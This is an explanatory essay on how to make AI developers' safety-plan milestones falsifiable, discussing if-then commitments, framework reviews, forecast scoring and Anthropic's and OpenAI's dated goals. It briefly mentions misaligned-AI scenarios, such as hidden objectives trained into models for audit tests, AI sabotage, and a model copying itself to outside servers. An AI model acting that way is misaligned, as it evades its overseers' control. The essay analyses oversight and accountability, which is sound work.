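# Falsifiable milestones and progress indicators in AI developers' safety plans

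## What makes a safety milestone falsifiable

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish *safety plans*, which describe, sometimes across several documents, how they will keep those systems safe as the systems improve. Much of what a plan describes does not exist yet, because the research is unfinished and nobody has built the systems it concerns. Outsiders therefore have to use intermediate results to judge whether the plan is working. A *milestone* is an intermediate result that the developer states in advance and promises or expects to reach by a date or before some event. A *progress indicator* is a quantity that outsiders can track over time to judge the plan, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard stops.

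A milestone is *falsifiable* if an observable outcome could show that its claim is false or its promise has been broken. Many statements in safety plans are not falsifiable, usually because they lack a number, a date or a name.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most safety plans centre on a *safety framework*, a standing policy that links levels of AI capability to tests and protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere,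 G42, Magic and Naver.

Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the developer must take a particular action or must already have taken it. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level required stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

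The reasoning behind a threshold takes the form of an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. In his worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Karnofsky makes these terms more specific in his endnotes. A substantial chance might be more than 10%, and the malicious person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant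 expertise. Two people who disagree about AI risk can then at least agree on what they would have to observe to conclude that a model has the capability.

An if-then commitment to have safeguards Y in place if a model reaches capability X is not itself a milestone. A developer can keep it for years without making any progress on Y, as long as no model reaches X, and can still keep it after that by stopping. But a developer that expects X in three years, and would rather not stop, needs Y within three years and parts of Y sooner, which gives it a roadmap of dated results. The Carnegie Endowment primer counts this roadmap among the main benefits of if-then commitments. The dated results are milestones, and an outsider can check them long before any model nears X.

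### Seven parts of a checkable promise

Suppose a developer writes, "We will invest heavily in alignment", meaning the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. No observation could contradict this, because any budget is heavy by some standard and a company can count a lot of ordinary product work as alignment. For an outsider to check whether the developer kept its promise, the promise must specify seven things: the result claimed, the measure, the pass mark, the date or triggering event, the judge, the evidence to be published, and the consequence of a miss. The example below adds these to the vague promise one at a time, using invented details.

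The first step in rewriting the commitment is to replace "invest", which names an effort, with a result, such as "We will have an auditing method that uncovers hidden objectives in our models." The developer could fail to meet that commitment. If a plan names no result, the developer can keep working indefinitely without ever being wrong, and most plans name no result for the hardest risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. For models that might escape human control, they found mostly research directions. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to its highest level of misalignment risk, a statement that stays true as long as anyone there is working on the problem.

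"Uncovers" could still mean anything from forming a vague suspicion to giving a full description, so the milestone needs a measure. Here, one team trains an unwanted objective into each of twenty models, and a second team, which does not know the objectives, has three days with each model. The measure is the number of objectives the second team describes correctly. Without a measure, two honest readers can disagree about what the same results mean. The phrase "meaningful uplift", which several developers use for the help a model gives to an attacker, has this problem because the frameworks do not specify how much help is meaningful.

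A falsifiable milestone also needs a pass mark, in this case at least sixteen of the twenty. If the developer does not set one beforehand, it can call nine encouraging and twelve a breakthrough. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse. As an example, they suggest requiring that jailbreaks, prompts crafted to make a model break its own rules, succeed less than 1% of the time. Some developers have set numerical thresholds for other risks. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind had a comparable figure for the same risk but dropped it in a later version of its framework.

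A safety milestone needs a deadline, such as "by 30 June 2027", because without one nobody can show that the developer has missed it. A triggering event can replace the date if somebody writes it down before it happens. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the problem with writing triggers afterwards. It lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, including an AI that exhibits "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", observes that models have since done or nearly done all of these things, and concludes that companies should pause. But no company agreed to those triggers in 2020, so a developer can reply that it would have worded them differently, and nobody can prove otherwise. The quoted trigger also sets no threshold, so even a company that had signed it could dispute whether one laboratory demonstration was enough.

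A milestone also needs someone to judge whether it has been met. In the rewritten promise, an outside institute trains the hidden objectives into the models and scores the answers. Current frameworks mostly leave judgement to the company. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. There is a case for letting the people who run a company decide whether to release a product. But whether sixteen out of twenty answers were correct is a separate question, and outsiders have little reason to believe the result if the company does its own scoring.

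Publishing the evidence lets people other than the judge check the result. The institute will release all twenty results, including failures, within thirty days and without the developer's edits. Without that clause, outsiders learn only that the developer reports a pass. None of the twelve companies commits in its framework to letting external evaluators publish without interference, and Stelling and colleagues scored them all zero on this point. A promise to publish is at least easy to check, because anyone can notice a missing document. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the customary report on a model's tests and limits), outsiders could see that it had not kept a commitment in its own framework to share evaluation results.

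The last part is the consequence of a miss. A promise without one is still falsifiable in the strict sense, since outsiders can establish that the developer fell short. What they cannot establish is whether the developer ever meant the result to bear on its decisions. Eight of the twelve frameworks score 25% or less on a clear commitment to stop development when protections prove insufficient, and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The invented developer ties its miss to something specific, and the whole promise now reads:

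> By 30 June 2027, our auditors will correctly describe at least 16 of 20 hidden objectives that an outside institute has trained into our models, with three days for each model. The institute will score the answers and publish all 20 results within 30 days. If we fall short, we will not cite such audits to justify releasing a model until we pass a repeat test.

People could still dispute whether the milestone was met, because the institute might hide the objectives badly or be too lenient about which descriptions it accepts as correct. But these are narrow disputes about a known test, and an outsider could settle most of them by reading the institute's report.

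### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

The original promise to invest concerned an *input*, meaning the money, staff and computing power that go into safety work. An *activity* is what people do with the inputs, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An *output* is what the work produces, such as a filter, a test suite or a report. An *outcome* is the change the developer wants the work to bring about, such as attackers failing to get weapons advice from the model.

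Anthropic's 2025 policy included both an input and an outcome for security. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks, lists among the policy's security requirements an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security and adjacent tasks. It also lists the standard this work was meant to achieve, which was that the company be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who want to steal model weights. An auditor with the staff list could check the percentage in a day, though there might be some dispute over which tasks count as adjacent. To check the protection, the auditor would have to know how the company would fare against attacks that have not yet happened.

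An input, such as hiring a security engineer, is both easy to check and weak evidence because the developer controls it directly and can deliver it whether or not the research succeeds. Efforts to secure the model weights can still fail in many ways after the hire. The engineer may address the wrong problem, the tool may not work, or it may work in a trial but fail against a real intruder. Hiring the engineer rules out none of these failures, whereas an output rules out some and a measured outcome rules out most.

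The outcome that matters may also be impossible to observe safely. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses this problem for weapons advice. The ideal experiment would give determined novices a model, equipment and an instruction to build and release a real weapon, then compare them with a control group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can instead have participants carry out analogous laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. They can also study which steps novices find hardest when a human expert advises them, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Or they can give the model exam questions in biology and chemistry, which was the most common approach when the primer was published. The more convenient the test, the less closely it resembles the real outcome. A poor exam score is decent evidence that a model could not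 replace an expert adviser, but a good score does not establish that it could. The invented audit has a similar gap, because an objective that a team plants on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

### Diagnostic value

How much should a met milestone change anyone's mind? The answer depends on two probabilities: that a developer whose plan is on track would meet the milestone, and that a developer whose plan is off track would meet it anyway. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and it measures the milestone's *diagnostic value*. By Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds they gave before the news by this ratio to get the odds they should give afterwards:

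odds after = odds before × P(result if on track) / P(result if off track)

An observer who thinks a plan is equally likely to be on or off track starts with odds of 1 to 1. If on-track developers meet an easy goal 90% of the time and off-track developers meet it 80% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the observer's belief that the plan is on track from 50% to about 53%. If on-track developers meet a hard goal 60% of the time and off-track developers meet it 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 6 and raises that belief from 50% to about 86%. A miss multiplies the odds by the ratio of the failure probabilities, which is 0.1/0.2 for the easy goal and 0.4/0.9 for the hard one.

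| Goal | Met if on track | Met if off track | Belief after success | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The two misses lower belief by about the same amount. For the easy goal, a miss lowers belief by 17 points, while a success raises it by only 3. Goals about inputs tend to have the same imbalance. For example, a developer's failure to hire its safety staff is a fair warning, even though success would have shown little.

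It takes about fifteen successes at easy goals to provide as much evidence as one success at the hard goal, and only if the easy successes are independent, which is rarely true of goals that one company sets for itself in one year. Success is informative to the extent that on-track developers are more likely to achieve it than off-track developers, so even a hard goal can be a weak test. If on-track developers meet a goal 10% of the time and off-track developers 8%, success raises a 50% belief that a developer is on track only to about 56%.

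The width of that gap depends largely on the pass mark. Suppose that in the invented example, an on-track developer's method finds each hidden objective with a probability of 80%, and an off-track developer's method with a probability of 50%. The twenty audits are independent. With a pass mark of ten, the good method passes almost every time and the poor one passes 59% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the developer is on track from 50% to 63%. With a pass mark of sixteen, the good method passes 63% of the time and the poor one less than 1% of the time, so a pass raises that probability to 99%. But the on-track developer then fails publicly more than a third of the time, and a failure lowers the probability to 27%, so a company that sets its own pass mark has an obvious reason to prefer ten.

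Nobody has measured these probabilities for real safety milestones, and observers will disagree about them. Writing them down still helps because it requires an estimate of how likely the goal was to be met anyway, which announcements of met goals usually omit. It also separates diagnostic value from falsifiability, since a promise to publish a blog post about safety by Friday can have all seven parts and still give an outsider almost no information.

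### What reviewers found in current frameworks

Stelling and colleagues carried out the fullest check of existing frameworks. They work or worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process). They scored each of the 12 companies on every criterion, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency.

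Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that competitors have already published, although strict promises may be easier to make for a company with less capable models.

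The gap varies by area. In governance, the best existing provisions add up to 75%, against a median of 20%. AI companies could copy the boards, auditors and risk officers familiar from banking and aviation. In risk analysis, which covers the measures and pass marks that milestones need, the best provisions add up to only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this may not exist yet. The information security scores support that suggestion. Google DeepMind scored 50% on quantitative security thresholds, where it could cite an existing scale, the security levels of the research organisation RAND. No company exceeded 10% on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse, where no such scale was available. The median score for measures against loss of control over AI systems was 6%.

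These figures do not measure falsifiability directly. Some criteria concern matters like workplace culture, and the reviewers scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. They gave credit for having a threshold without assessing whether it was set at the right level. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had itself contributed to G42's framework, which ranked third. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a separate panel graded companies on their safety practices as a whole, similarly reported "critical gaps in risk management and safety planning" across the industry.

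Developers have a serious argument for loose wording: the science is young, and a company that fixes a number too early may end up working towards the wrong one. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that today's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Stelling and colleagues agree in part. They conclude that the frameworks as written are better suited to a company's own learning than to helping outsiders hold it to account, a use that lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to assume. But this is a better argument for revising a pass mark than for leaving it out. A developer that sets a pass mark of sixteen out of twenty and later finds the test too easy can raise the mark and publish its reason, which outsiders can then judge. If it never wrote down a mark, they cannot tell whether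 it learned anything.

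## Forecasts and commitments to act

Safety plans contain both *action commitments*, which state what the developer will do, and *forecast claims*, which state what it expects to happen. The two often appear in the same paragraph. "We will publish a report by 1 January" is an action commitment, and the developer has broken it if there is no report by 2 January. "We expect to have finished most of this work by January" is a forecast claim, which may turn out wrong without the developer having broken its word. Readers who confuse the two will either accuse developers unfairly or excuse broken commitments.

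### Telling them apart

One way to tell a forecast from a commitment is to ask what the developer would have to admit if the stated thing did not happen. It would have to admit only that it was wrong if the statement was a forecast, but that it had not done what it said it would do if the statement was a commitment.

When the wording does not show whether a statement is a forecast or a commitment, it helps to ask whether the developer could bring about the outcome simply by deciding to, as it could with publishing a report but not with the success of a research project. This test does not settle every case. A client may hold a builder to a promise to finish a house by June, even though the builder does not control the weather. A developer can likewise promise a research result and accept the blame if the research fails, as long as it makes clear that it is doing so.

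Current plans contain clear forecasts, clear commitments to act, and many statements that fall between the two. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it first set in February 2026 and last revised on 19 October. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain that roadmap and to issue Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how far the company has automated its own research and includes some statements about safety.

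| Sentence | Developer | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | Commitment | Six months pass without a report |
| "We will either publish a proposal or publish an explanation" (on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027) | Anthropic | Commitment with two ways to keep it | Neither document appears by the date |
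| "we expect to have accomplished most of the goals listed above" | Anthropic | Forecast | Most goals remain unmet when the stated capability arrives |
| "We expect to continually be able to meet the criteria" (for guarding against sabotage by AI) | Anthropic | Forecast, with a disclaimer of any guarantee | Anthropic fails to meet the criteria |
| "We aim to establish comprehensive, centralized records" (of AI development, by 1 January 2027) | Anthropic | Statement of intention | Nobody tried |
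| "we will respond appropriately including by slowing or stopping our development" | OpenAI | Conditional commitment | OpenAI finds a risk unacceptable and carries on regardless |

"We aim" and "we will strive" are the hardest to grade because they describe effort. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it may change them for other reasons, such as a better understanding of the risks. When it lowers a goal, outsiders can see the new goal and the company's explanation, but not whether the people involved changed their minds about the risk or ran out of time. OpenAI's sentence about slowing or stopping has a similar weakness because it applies only when OpenAI itself finds a risk unacceptable.

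The word "will" in a safety plan is not a reliable sign of a commitment. Anthropic's roadmap includes the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its important AI development work and uses AI to search them for threats. A table in its policy lists this under "We will", among the measures for the point at which AI can automate the work of top research teams, and a footnote describes that column as a summary of "commitments". Yet Anthropic writes in the policy's introduction that roadmap goals "are not hard commitments but rather public goals". If its models reach that level before the records exist, Anthropic will have missed a goal according to the introduction, but broken a commitment according to the table. The introduction addresses the question most directly, so "goal" is the fairer reading, but Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity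 by using one term throughout.

### Grading each kind

To grade a commitment as kept or broken, outsiders need to know who will do what, and by when. The Risk Report sentence includes all three. Outsiders also need to be able to see whether the act was done. For example, one of Anthropic's early roadmap goals was to write an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that there would be none. Anyone could check for the new goal or the announcement, but only people with access to the report could check that it existed.

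A forecast needs a probability and a *resolution rule*, which specifies in advance how people will decide whether the event happened. Anthropic expects to have accomplished "most of the goals listed above" but gives neither. The list also keeps changing, which makes the rule harder to reconstruct. Anthropic gave five examples of the goals its forecast covers, and by 19 October it had removed all or part of four of them from the list, some as completed and one as retired. A reader in 2027 would have to choose which version of the list to use.

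With a probability and a rule, outsiders can score a set of forecasts. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose a developer gives each of five goals a 70% chance and achieves three. Each success contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the average is (3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) / 5 = 0.25. Giving every goal a 50% chance also scores 0.25, whatever happens, so the developer's forecasts scored no better than those of someone who knew nothing about the company.

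Five goals are too few to support much of a conclusion, however. Even if the goals are independent and 70% is the right probability for each, the developer will achieve three or fewer about 47% of the time. Judging the forecasts would require results from more goals.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A developer that believes 70% and states 70% can expect a score of 0.21. If it states 95% to sound confident, its expected score worsens to about 0.27. The score does not reward ambition, since a company that puts 99% on five trivial goals and meets them all will score almost zero. It measures how well a developer knows its own prospects, so an observer must judge separately whether the goals were worth setting.

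None of this works when forecasts express confidence in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of roadmap goals the company has met, changed or retired, has several examples. The company was "highly confident" that it would finish the data report. It had "moderate confidence" that it could build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. For its alignment assessments, it had high confidence in most of the work and moderate confidence in the parts that rely on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

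If "moderate" means 55%, a success gets a Brier score of 0.20 and a miss 0.30. If it means 85%, a success gets 0.02 and a miss 0.72. Anthropic did not say which it meant, so it can claim to have been unsure after a miss and confident after a success. The labels still rank the goals, and with dozens of goals outsiders could check whether Anthropic met the "high" ones more often than the "moderate" ones, but the archive holds only five. Anthropic also gave useful reasons for its labels. For the jailbreak method, it had a technical path in mind but noted that progress in research "may be hard to predict". It could have given a probability alongside that explanation.

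### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself two targets, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it a goal and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman's warning shows that OpenAI was not promising success, but nobody can score the warning as a forecast because it is compatible with any probability of success below 100%.

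On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition, took the measurements and declared the result itself. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had described the intern in much the same terms in March, six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute.

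OpenAI published more evidence about its internal work than developers usually do. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an AI agent's running time, for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company noted that its computing supply had also grown.

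These figures mostly measure use. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but an agent can run all day and produce nothing of value. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The evidence closest to the definition is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI described its measurement efforts as "still preliminary".

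The need for human help does not by itself contradict the claim, because the definition includes "under human direction" and human interns need help too. The larger problem is that four to eight hours is at most one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days, and OpenAI's account of interventions suggests that agents need more steering as tasks get harder. OpenAI also did not say how often the system had to succeed at multi-day tasks, or with how many interventions, to count as an intern. The target was still falsifiable in a weak sense, because a system that could never finish such a task would have failed the definition. But OpenAI would have decided whether a system that finished one in ten passed.

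The 2028 target is defined even more loosely. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes OpenAI's goal at the announcement, which was to have a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means". In September 2026 the company described a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn described one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A supervised assistant that speeds up existing projects might meet the first description but not the second. OpenAI has until March 2028 to publish a set of tasks, a success rate and a limit on human help. The earlier it does so, the more meaningful its eventual verdict on whether it met the target will be.

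### The four-year alignment aim

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people, with the aim "to solve this problem within four years". The company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the effort. This pledge was a commitment, because OpenAI could keep it by allocating the computers. The four-year aim was closer to a forecast. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem.

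The four years end in July 2027. Whether OpenAI has met its aim will depend on which technical challenges count as the core ones and on who has to be convinced that they are solved. The company's statements suggest that it will miss the deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement). In an essay published the same day, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

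The 2023 team planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human-level ability and then use it to align more capable systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*. OpenAI now expects to have its automated AI researcher, which it says could also do alignment research, in March 2028. The two systems may not be the same, but if the earlier plan needed the later system, OpenAI has scheduled it for eight months after the team's deadline for finishing the work.

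A missed forecast of this kind would be informative, even though it would not be a broken promise and OpenAI warned readers that it might fail. If in 2023 OpenAI had given a 70% probability of success, a failure would contribute 0.49 to its Brier score, and readers could weigh its later optimism accordingly. Because OpenAI gave no number, readers can only note that it was optimistic.

### Do developers date capabilities more precisely than safety?

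OpenAI's recent statements suggest that it sets dates more readily for research targets than for safety results. It set a month for each of its two research targets, but its September 2026 post gives no date for knowing how to do recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki wrote in his essay that he hoped and expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, but Kahn's account of the essay includes no date for the slowdowns or the standards. The difficulty of predicting research cannot fully explain the missing dates, because OpenAI set a deadline for the intern even though Altman thought the company might totally fail to build it. However, the four-year aim shows that OpenAI was once willing to set a date for a safety result too.

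Anthropic dates its safety goals more precisely than its forecast of AI capabilities. Its roadmap sets target dates to the day, such as 1 January 2027 for automated investigation of attacks on its systems and 1 July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. Anthropic describes AI that can automate the work of top research teams only as "plausible, as soon as early 2027".

The companies differ less on alignment research than on safety goals overall. Most of Anthropic's dated goals concern things it can build or publish, such as records, monitoring systems and policy proposals. On 19 October 2026 it retired its one alignment goal, and it has not set a dated replacement while it considers which goals would be most effective. So neither company currently has a public date by which it expects to know how to align much more capable systems. Two companies are a small sample, and an honest developer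 may have no idea when such a result will come, but it can express that uncertainty in a forecast. Outsiders would learn a good deal about how the company sees its position from a forecast such as "20% by the end of 2028".

### The argument over soft public goals

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with roadmap goals, which sound much less firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and his argument applies to soft goals in general.

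Karnofsky argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner trying to beat a personal record will post a better time than one trying to beat the world record. Anthropic's old policy pushed the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons advice, because staff in many departments knew that the company had declared this goal and that its leaders backed it. The protections required at the next level were so far out of reach that they never created the same urgency. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

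Karnofsky also argues that strict consequences distort judgement. If declaring a model dangerous would force a company to stop work, the people making that decision face enormous pressure to find that the model is not dangerous. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the old policy, but he felt this pressure. And because the field changes quickly, a rigid promise may commit a company to work that turns out to do little for safety, which staff then carry out exactly as written while ignoring its purpose.

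The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy "is a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was to make Anthropic keep its agreements even when that became expensive, or at least admit that it had not kept them. Under the new policy, Anthropic can change the goals and decides whether its own arguments for safety are strong enough. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company, though they wanted commitments largely so that they could rely less on trust.

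Karnofsky responds to the complaint that Anthropic can revise its promises at any time by saying that revision is slow. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay replied that if the process is so slow, Anthropic would lose little by committing to a published procedure it could not bypass. Karnofsky's point is also about the policy, not the roadmap, which is easier to change. In May 2026, Anthropic moved one of the roadmap's target dates by more than four months, ten days before the deadline.

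Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is harder to dismiss, but it also applies to soft goals. A company that grades itself has a reason to declare a goal met even if the only penalty is embarrassment. Removing the penalty can reduce that pressure, but so can having someone else do the grading. Karnofsky also relies on embarrassment, along with annoyed leaders and performance reviews, to make the roadmap work. A company will be embarrassed only if other people can see that it missed its goal, so his argument for soft goals also supports stating them precisely.

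Williams and Freund, writing for the governance institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, narrowly side with Karnofsky. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. But they note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they suggest promises it could easily have made, such as minimum staffing or investment for each roadmap goal. Karnofsky's objections have little force against such promises, because keeping them does not depend on how the research turns out. For the jailbreak method, Anthropic could have committed to a minimum team size and to publishing a comparison with the bug bounty by 1 January 2027, whatever the result. It could also have stated a probability that the method would beat the bug bounty. Outsiders would then have had two promises to check and a forecast to score,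 and Anthropic could still have failed at the research without breaking either promise.

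## Safety work that must be finished before a given capability level

A promise to finish a safeguard by 1 January 2027 helps only if the models that need it arrive after that date, and they may arrive sooner if capability research moves faster than the developer expected. An *ordering condition* instead requires the safety result to exist before any model reaches a stated capability threshold, so the deadline shifts with the pace of AI progress.

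If-then commitments require a developer to finish certain safety work before its models reach a given capability level. Anthropic's policy had such a requirement for the next capability level until version 3.0 removed it. But a developer that starts work on the protections just before the capability arrives will probably not finish in time, so a useful plan also has to specify when the work starts.

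### Dates and events

Suppose in January 2027 a developer's best model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The developer believes it will need a method for finding hidden objectives before its models can do 160-hour tasks, and it promises the method by the end of December. If task length doubles every seven months, models reach 160 hours in March 2028, about two months after the method is ready. If it doubles every four months, they reach 160 hours in September 2027. The developer can then keep its promise and still spend four months with a model it considers dangerous and has no way to audit.

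A deadline set as a date can also come too early. If the doubling takes a year, models do not reach 160 hours until January 2029, and researchers who hurried to meet the deadline may have settled for a worse method than they could have built with more time. Setting the date too early usually does less harm than setting it too late.

A date has the advantage that everybody can tell when it has passed. An ordering condition fails if nobody notices that a model has crossed the threshold. The threshold may be vague, or the developer may have reasons to interpret its own test results generously. Capability also arrives in jumps, because a developer trains a new model and measures it afterwards. If the last model could do 60-hour tasks and the next one can do 200-hour tasks, it crossed any threshold between those levels during training. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the condition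 to the next model's predicted ability before training begins.

An ordering condition on its own also gives outsiders nothing to check until a model reaches the capability threshold. A plan can fix this by combining a date with the capability condition: "by 31 December 2027, or before any of our models can do 160-hour tasks, whichever comes first". Outsiders can then check the safety work against the date even if no model has reached the threshold, and the work is due sooner if capabilities advance quickly.

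### When the work has to start

Suppose that a capability measure doubles every d months and that the safety work takes L months. The measure doubles L/d times while the work is under way, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To finish in time, the developer must start while the measure is no higher than:

start level = danger level / 2^(L/d)

METR's *time horizon* is a natural measure to try this on. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The danger level could be set at, for example, 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, though nobody has shown that models become dangerous at any particular time horizon.

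| Doubling time | Start level for 9 months of work | Start level for 18 months of work | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 66 hours | 27 hours | 23 months |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 7 hours | 13 months |
| 3 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours | 10 months |

METR reported a doubling time of roughly seven months when it introduced the time-horizon measure in 2025, and more recent estimates are shorter. At the seven-month rate, a developer with nine months of safety work ahead of it can wait to start until its models' time horizon is 41% of the danger level. If the doubling time is three months, it must start at one eighth of the danger level, when the danger may still look remote. Overruns are also more dangerous when progress is fast. If the work takes 18 months instead of nine, the developer finishes nine months late, and at a three-month doubling time its models' time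 horizon will have reached eight times the danger level.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which may be too optimistic. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI assistance. A developer that expects a seven-month doubling time would start work when its models reach 66 hours. If the doubling time then fell to three and a half months, the models would reach 160 hours after four and a half months, when the work was half done.

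AI might speed up safety research too. If L and d both halve, their ratio stays the same, so the start level changes only if one shrinks faster than the other. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested that d could shrink faster. He wrote that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these might outpace advances in monitoring and safety, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

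All three nine-month start levels are above 16 hours, where METR calls its readings unreliable with its current set of tasks. It gave this warning in 2026, as the strongest models reached that length. A developer that planned to start at 34 hours would be waiting for a reading that nobody can reliably take. It could instead start at 16 hours, the last reliable reading. Going from 16 to 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings, so nine months of work would finish in time at all three rates, though with only a month to spare at the fastest. Once its models have passed 16 hours, the developer has to either start immediately, without knowing how much time it has left, or find another measure.

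### Triggers that somebody can measure

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), Matteo Pistillo proposes watching instead for *precursory capabilities*, simpler abilities that come before the dangerous one. For example, a model that could copy itself to outside servers and survive there would first have to be able to obtain computing power and keep software running without help. Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a common list of precursors for developers to cite in their frameworks, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start it.

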